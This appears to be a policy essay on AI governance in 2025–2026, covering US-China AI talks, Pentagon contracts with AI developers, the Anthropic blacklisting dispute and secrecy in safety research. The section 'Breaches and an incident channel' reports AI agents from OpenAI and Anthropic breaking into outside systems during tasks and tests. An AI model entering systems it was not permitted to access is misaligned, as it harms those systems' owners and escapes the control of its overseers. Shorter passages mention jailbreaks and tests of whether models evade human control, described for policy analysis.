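The Paris summit of February 2025 took place three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released R1. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI and warned them against working with authoritarian governments. About 60 countries, including China, signed a mild statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had both founded AI safety institutes, refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain refused partly because it thought the text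 did not address national security well enough.

Britain and the United States then renamed their AI institutes. Three days after the summit, Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", yet the center's new duties included assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries. Only the British institute has "security" in its name, which reflected fear of misuse by anyone, but the American center's duties included watching a rival.

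The UN moved slowly in the other direction. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on how to govern it. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

At the India summit in New Delhi the same month, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. Its commitments were voluntary, and most of it concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. It regained the wide membership of the Bletchley declaration by including much less about danger.

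### A hacking model and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of its ability to attack computer systems. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear gain in its ability to find them. In May Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017.

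During the summit, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The plan treats terrorists and criminals as a danger to both governments. Kennedy had similarly hoped that worry about third countries would bring Moscow to a test ban. Bessent also gave a reason for the talks that was unrelated to shared danger, saying they were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubting that they would be the same if China were equally far ahead.

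In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes that Mythos at least partly drove the move towards AI talks. In Lee's account, Beijing first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave its telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. If Lee is right, fear of a rival's capability helped bring Beijing to talks, though Lee also expects China to speed up its own work on AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves.

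Trump and Xi agreed only to hold talks on AI, the lowest level of cooperation, which Biden and Xi had already reached in November 2023. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. Trump told reporters that the two sides had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and Briefs.co's *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026) noted that the trip ended without a formal framework. On May 19 a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he justified it by the "common welfare of the international community".

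Accusations continued alongside the talks. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", while Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. In June a Chinese spokeswoman called AI "a new frontier for all humanity" that rivalry should not dominate (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). In July, however, Beijing founded its own bloc, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 members include none of the large Western democracies (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

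### Breaches and an incident channel

Over the summer, AI agents broke into real computer systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected the models to the internet.

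Unlike the dangers experts had described at Bletchley, these incidents had already happened. None was catastrophic, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. They also showed why an incident channel would be useful, because software can cross a border without anyone ordering an attack. A government that finds an American agent in its hospital records has to decide whether the American government sent it.

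On September 20 Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They discussed AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although they had held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council had led the American side in Geneva, but in 2026 AI was part of Bessent's work, and he was also negotiating tariffs. Security officials had not taken over the issue, contrary to what critics of emergency framing expect.

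Three days after the New York meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to start with limits that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build a global alert system and ways to check that they were keeping their promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

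Some speakers worried as much about safety measures as about the dangers of AI. Pakistan, a member of the new Chinese-led organization, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that built-in safeguards had blocked his team from using closed American models against the attack by OpenAI's models. His team defended itself with an open Chinese model instead.

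Trump publicly rejected alarm about AI. He told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. The summit produced the most concrete AI agreement yet between the United States and China.

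The two governments published separate accounts of the result. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

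| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the American title does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither account uses the language of emergency. The Chinese list places AI between cooperation against narcotics and the loan of two giant pandas. The Chinese ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

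A working channel would be on the third rung of the ladder, above declarations, but so far the United States and China have only promised one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has said which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Washington and Moscow had their 1963 hotline working about ten weeks after they agreed to it. An AI channel also depends on private companies, since a government can't warn another about a breach that the developer has not reported. The Medicare case suggests that reporting could take months.

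### What happened in November

Bessent spoke about the dialogue in New York on November 10, a week before Trump left for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan contained no commitment to slow development.

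It isn't clear that a separate November round took place. The Korea Times had taken the White House's wording to mean the leaders' own meeting, and the Reuters and Xinhua accounts of Shenzhen mention no other AI session. If the round was Trump and Xi's November 19 meeting, it settled very little in writing. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two had agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology.

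The more important claim came from Bessent the next day, in an interview that AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he said humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover a drone choosing a target. At another, he said no "major military operation" would begin without a human, a rule that most armies would follow anyway. Xinhua's account, which Xiong (2026) reproduces in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for human control, but it does not mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments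 had put it in writing.

Bessent used both framings in the same interview. He said that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge, and that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The leaders still met and talked about AI, and the friendly meeting did not loosen the limits.

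### Pledges at home and rules for weapons

On September 29, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord is stronger than the pledges that seven companies made to Biden in July 2023, because it has deadlines and outside auditors to check compliance. But it is not legally binding and makes no commitments to other countries. It could still help an agreement later, since a government that knows what its own companies are doing has more to offer a foreign one.

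Governments began talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, in 2013, before the present alarm about AI. The talks take place under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. On November 21, 2026, two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

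Campaigners for these rules have mostly argued, as the landmine campaigners did, that the weapons would kill civilians and that machines should not decide who dies. The convention's five-yearly review conference set the date for a decision, so that summer's breaches had little effect on the timing. The American position in Geneva also qualifies Bessent's announcement. In the same week, the administration welcomed human control of military AI as an understanding between leaders but opposed a quick route to putting anything similar into law.

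### Which steps followed an alarm

The table lists the main international steps except the two UN resolutions and the Council of Europe convention. "Alarm" means that a prominent warning or incident involving AI itself occurred in the months before the step.

| Step | Rung | Were the United States and China both in? | Alarm beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Declarations | Yes | Extinction statement |
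| Geneva talks, agreed November 2023 | Talks | Yes | Extinction statement |
| Seoul statements, May 2024 | Declarations | No, China did not sign | None new |
| Lima nuclear statement, November 2024 | Declarations | Yes | None new |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Declarations | No, the United States refused | None, apart from talk of a race after DeepSeek |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Talks | No, the United States later voted against the panel's members | None new |
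| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Declarations | Yes | None new |
| Beijing agreement to talk, May 2026 | Talks | Yes | Mythos |
| Washington incident channel, September 2026 | Incident channels, if it works | Yes | Breaches by AI agents |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Declarations, unwritten | Yes, by Bessent's account | Breaches by AI agents |
| Decision to draft autonomous weapons rules, November 2026 | Talks | Yes | Older humanitarian campaign |

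All five steps that followed an alarm included both powers, compared with three of the six that did not follow one. This is weak evidence that alarm helps, since a split at least this lopsided would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time if alarm made no difference. The steps are also not independent, because one expert warning preceded both steps of 2023 and a single series of summits produced three of the steps of 2026. The figures would change slightly if the summer's breaches were counted as an alarm for the weapons talks, or if the Shenzhen understanding were left out because only one side has described it.

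The incident channel is the highest rung on the ladder that Washington and Beijing have reached together, and it followed real breaches. Yet *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump, who agreed to it, had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He could accept a notification system, which Bessent had justified by national security and the risk of misunderstanding, without accepting the shared-threat framing. Alarm may have influenced officials below the president, or the breaches may simply have made a practical need obvious.

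Relations between the two countries were also improving before all five of these steps. Biden and Xi were restoring contacts in late 2023, and Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce in October 2025, six months before Mythos. The Lima statement came during the first thaw, without any new alarm. In this record, no warning about a common danger brought the two governments together while their relations were getting worse.

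## The contract record: AI developers and defence establishments

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. By May 2026 OpenAI and seven other technology companies had agreed to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Critics of emergency framing predict this kind of change. The order of events and the companies' stated reasons are a rough test of whether alarm caused it.

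### Four companies change their rules

The Pentagon sought commercial AI long before ChatGPT. In 2017 it began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, with Google as one of the contractors. Several thousand Google employees objected, and in 2018 the company decided to let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other companies were willing to do defence work. According to Transformer, Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. The developers of the leading general-purpose models mostly held back from defence work until 2024.

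| Date | Company | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still forbade developing weapons | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cybersecurity tools |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors | American open models should do better than Chinese ones |
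| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic | Offered its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies through Amazon and the data company Palantir | Faster analysis of large amounts of data, with responsible use |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance | Global competition, in which "democracies should lead in AI development" |

Meta and Google justified the change by pointing to international rivalry. Meta was also dealing with an embarrassing Reuters report, published three days earlier, that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. OpenAI and Anthropic talked mainly about usefulness. But a month before the Palantir deal, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published an essay proposing an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals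 and gain military superiority.

Framing AI as a shared threat seems to have made little difference. Leaders at all of these companies except Meta had signed the 2023 extinction statement, yet all four began accepting defense customers within about a year of one another.

### What else could have drawn them in

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The notice from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), describes "agentic" tools, which carry out multi-step tasks, for warfare, intelligence and office work. Doug Matty, who ran the office, said AI was helping the military "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". The newspaper Dawn linked the government's growing use of AI to a White House order that April.

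The sums were small for companies of this size. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it signed their agreement in June 2025. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* gives the agreements a two-year term. Spending the full amount over that term would have come to $100 million a year, about 1 percent of the $10 billion in yearly revenue that OpenAI was then on course to earn. The companies may have hoped for larger contracts later, or that the government's trust would attract private customers, but the awards alone can't have been much of an incentive.

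Competition among the companies fits the dates of the rule changes better than the change of administration does. Three of the four companies changed their rules while Joe Biden was president, and in October 2024 Biden had told security agencies to adopt frontier AI faster. Meta and Anthropic made their announcements three days apart. Google, which had the strictest pledge, changed its rules last, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

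Google is the most useful case because it made opposite decisions about working with the Pentagon in 2018 and 2025. The Pentagon's demand can't explain the difference, since it existed both times. By 2025 Google's competitors had entered the defence market, its models could do far more, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and politicians of both parties talked about a race with China. The contract record doesn't show how much each of these changes mattered. Rivalry framing probably made defence work easier to justify to employees and the public, but the Pentagon's demand and funding already existed.

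### What the contracts require

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing the government. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on missions and threats, and the companies would advise it on strategy and on where AI was heading. The companies also agreed to take part in war games and to provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their future models might bring. The stated aims included refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

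This relationship is closer than an ordinary software sale, though the Pentagon does not run the companies' research. A contract amendment dated February 27, 2026, deepened OpenAI's involvement by allowing its engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the combatant commands that direct American forces overseas.

The government blacked out later additions to what the companies must deliver, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These redactions are a small example of classification, another harm that critics expect from treating AI risk as an emergency.

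### Anthropic's two conditions

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

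Two events in January 2026 led to a dispute over the bans. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. Pentagon officials claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denied. The Pentagon also issued three memoranda meant to make the military "AI-first", summarized in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). That month Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

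*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe how the break happened. On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Hegseth publicly ordered the department to label the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks. In early March, the Pentagon formally applied the label and ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

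The supply-risk label lets the government keep a company out of defense contracts because of a risk of spying or sabotage. Anthropic's lawyer argued that officials normally reserve it for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer added that a department unhappy with Claude could simply have stopped buying it. Pentagon officials answered that the military could not negotiate with a supplier over individual uses.

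Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached different decisions. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work.

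On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

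On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Claude to other models and would move the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the $200 million ceiling on its contract. Defense ties evidently affect a developer's revenue mostly through its other customers, many of whom also work for the Pentagon.

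### An emergency used against limits

The dispute closely follows the Copenhagen School's account. Hegseth described a supplier's conditions as a threat to national security and used a power meant for unusual dangers. One audience, the appeals court, accepted this, while Judge Lin did not. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in the active war with Iran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI supplier during a war.

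The danger that AI models would be too cautious persuaded the appeals court. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The case counts against the hope that emergency powers will bring limits on AI, because the government used such a power to punish a developer that insisted on limits. However, war and a new defense secretary seem to have influenced the government more than any warning about AI, and a different administration might have used the same law differently.

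Competition among developers made the punishment effective. On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced deals for "lawful operational use" of AI on classified networks, and the list grew to eight companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. In its official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department says it wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that, as a side effect, no single company can enforce its own rules when the military can switch between models.

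The remaining companies kept some written restrictions. Google's classified agreement, signed in April, allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

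It's unclear how much these clauses would restrain a determined official. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon at least requested the wording, though OpenAI says it rejected it and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract.

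Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Employee protest changed Google's policy in 2018, but in 2026 it didn't stop OpenAI or Google from signing.

### Did the alarm lower the safety bar?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, and Sarah Myers West argue that talk of an AI race and of human extinction has weakened the standards for military AI. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped create the formal analysis of technological risk. In Starr's approach, engineers estimate how often a system will cause harm, and society decides, through its elected and regulatory bodies, how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Developers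 then had to show that a particular system stayed within the limit when used in a particular way.

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have broken this procedure in two ways. Talk of an arms race makes delay look more dangerous than failure, so decision makers accept risks they would reject in a power station or an aircraft. Talk of future catastrophe leads companies to test whether a model could evade human control or help someone do great harm, which reveals little about whether it will misread a satellite image. Companies also borrow the term "safety case" from safety engineering, where it normally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specified use. They have applied it to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without quantifying them.

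A widely used engineering scale grades safety systems by how often they fail when needed, from at most one failure in 10,000 uses at the strictest level to as many as one in ten at the loosest. The Fudan analysis cites a Pentagon official who said that American forces had used Maven, now a Palantir system, in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Software that made one serious error in 10,000 uses would have made about one such error in that campaign, and software that made one in ten would have made 1,300. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of Maven's accuracy. Human operators should catch some of the errors, but at an average of about 340 targets a day, a commander has little time to check each one.

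The paper's argument is more convincing on arms races. It cites a Pentagon task force that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and officials did justify such haste by the need to stay ahead of China. It is harder to blame talk of extinction for that haste. JD Vance's remark about "hand-wringing", which the paper also quotes, was an attack on people who worry about AI safety. And Anthropic, the company most identified with warnings of catastrophe, lost its Pentagon business partly because it said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Khlaaf wants decision makers to use this kind of evidence about reliability.

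Khlaaf does not think Anthropic's stand solves the problem. In an interview with The Intercept, Khlaaf objected to private companies deciding the limits of warfare at all, because that is the duty of states. On this view, the two parties to the dispute should not have been settling the question by contract.

### The case for bringing developers inside

Supporters of defense ties expect them to bring more scrutiny than the commercial market does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires legal review, testing of hardware and software, and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Companies that work with the government can also learn from it who is trying to misuse their models. Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* reports that Anthropic agreed, as part of its award, to anticipate and reduce adversaries' uses of AI. Such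 risk forecasts could also warn officials early about a dangerous capability, which few laws require companies to do.

This argument has some merit, and classified networks are also harder for thieves to reach than ordinary cloud servers. But the forecasts come from companies that profit if the Pentagon buys more, a conflict of interest that Khlaaf stresses. The evidence that defense ties bring better testing is also weak. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half in May 2025. A year later, Michael told senators that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract is entirely blacked out, and the released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, so legislators and outside experts can't easily judge the oversight.

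Oversight may simply be behind the technology, in which case it could improve. Officials wrote the autonomous weapons directive before the current models existed, and they wrote it for weapons, whereas a language model may only sort the information a commander uses to choose a target. The Fudan analysis suggests requiring logs of a model's prompts and answers, a record of any change to its safety settings, and independent audits of its use on classified networks. These rules would be sensible for any military, including China's.

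### How the contracts look from Beijing

Limits on frontier AI would need China's agreement, so it matters whether Beijing now sees American developers as arms makers. There is little direct evidence that it does. In 2023 Beijing put Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary on its "unreliable entity list" over weapons for Taiwan, and in October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries. But those companies had supplied Taiwan, while the AI developers' contracts are with the Pentagon. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so sanctions would have little effect on them, and a lack of sanctions wouldn't mean that Beijing considered them harmless.

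Chinese commentary has been fairly restrained. The Fudan analysis describes commercial AI as entering American "military infrastructure" and warns that models may shape decisions even if they do not fire weapons. It treats the companies as participants in a governance problem, not as enemies. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported the April ruling as a legal story and mentioned the dispute over autonomous weapons without comment. Both texts are in English and address foreign readers, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese officials or generals think.

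Lizzi Lee described Beijing as alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a month after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. If Lee is right, Chinese officials feared what Anthropic could build even while it was at odds with the US military, so it did not need a defence contract to alarm them.

The United States has gone further than China in treating the other country's AI developers as military suppliers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on a trade blacklist, saying that the company was helping to modernize China's armed forces. Eight months earlier, Zhipu had signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit. If the Chinese government applied the same test to OpenAI or Google, it could cite published American defence contracts.

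The contracts haven't stopped diplomacy. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel while eight companies were supplying classified networks, and the appeals court upheld the ban on Claude on the day Xi left Washington. Any harm to cooperation is more likely to appear when governments discuss binding limits, because the American military now relies on frontier models for work it considers important. According to the Fudan analysis, the administration asked Congress to raise the budget of one Pentagon group on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. A limit that would have mattered little to commanders in 2023 would now take away capabilities they use. The military replaced Anthropic within months, which showed that commanders depend on the technology more than on any one company.

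The dispute is also relevant to the understanding about human control of military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit. Nine months earlier, the Pentagon had refused to let a supplier write a ban on autonomous warfare into a contract. It objected to a company setting the rule, and may still accept one agreed between governments. But Chinese negotiators who know this history have good reason to ask for that rule in writing.

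## The record on secrecy and the sharing of AI safety research

To agree on limits for AI, governments need a shared understanding of what the systems can do and which safeguards work. Much of that knowledge comes from tests by a few companies and government institutes, most of them in the United States and Britain. Critics of emergency framing expect security agencies to keep this knowledge from other countries. That has happened in part, but private organizations made several of the decisions to withhold information, and some of the secrecy would make sense even without rival powers.

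### What a leak could do

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, classified the information held by the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs) according to the risks of sharing it with their partner institutes abroad.

| Advice | Examples | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of an AI incident, testing standards, testing software | Almost none |
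| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, results for released models | Misusers could learn from them, and developers might object |
| Keep from the wider group for now | Model weights, test results for unreleased models, detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies | Competitors or criminals could copy or steal a leading model |

Weights need the most protection, because anyone with a copy can run the model without oversight and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall a leaked file. Test methods are harder to judge, because finding the worst a model can do requires drawing out its full ability, and the same techniques help people who want to use that ability. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025),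 and some developers now build the instruction into their models. Safeguards have the same problem, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

Tests of AI models' biological abilities can reveal dangerous information. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends publishing the general method and main findings but sharing the full threat scenario only with trusted experts. It recommends disclosing a specific weakness only to the developer and others who need to act. Evaluators could tell more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

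ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, adds a reason for secrecy unrelated to attackers. If test questions become public, developers may end up training later models on them, which spoils the test as leaking an exam would.

These rules suggest a way to tell protective secrecy from rivalry. Protective secrecy withholds information because its content could endanger any state. A jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards, is as dangerous in the hands of a criminal in Ohio as in Shanghai, and it needs to stay secret only until the developer fixes the weakness. Secrecy aimed at a rival withholds information because of who would receive it, and often covers harmless information too. The American nuclear secrecy law of 1946 did both, because it protected real weapons knowledge but also withheld it from Britain and set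 no end date.

In practice, the two kinds of secrecy overlap in decisions about whom to trust. ISED's guide would let evaluators send jailbreak methods to trustworthy parties, such as members of the international network of safety institutes. China does not belong to that network, so the limits on sharing dangerous content depend partly on the recipient's country.

### What rivals could study together

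Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety research to see which ones rival governments could work on together at the least risk. They say joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They divide the first risk in two, because better capabilities might spread everywhere or might help the rival more than the leader.

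| Area | Example | Main risk | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Partners learn about each other's hardware, or plant a flaw that lets them fake compliance | More suitable |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the standard to suit its own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | Harder |
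| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | Partners reveal methods or details of national defenses | Harder |

Verification research is well suited to sharing because it involves checking a claim that someone has already made. Checking whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out what data the company used. The partners could guard against planted flaws by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. Protocols are also well suited to sharing because they contain what all the parties already know, so there is little to leak.

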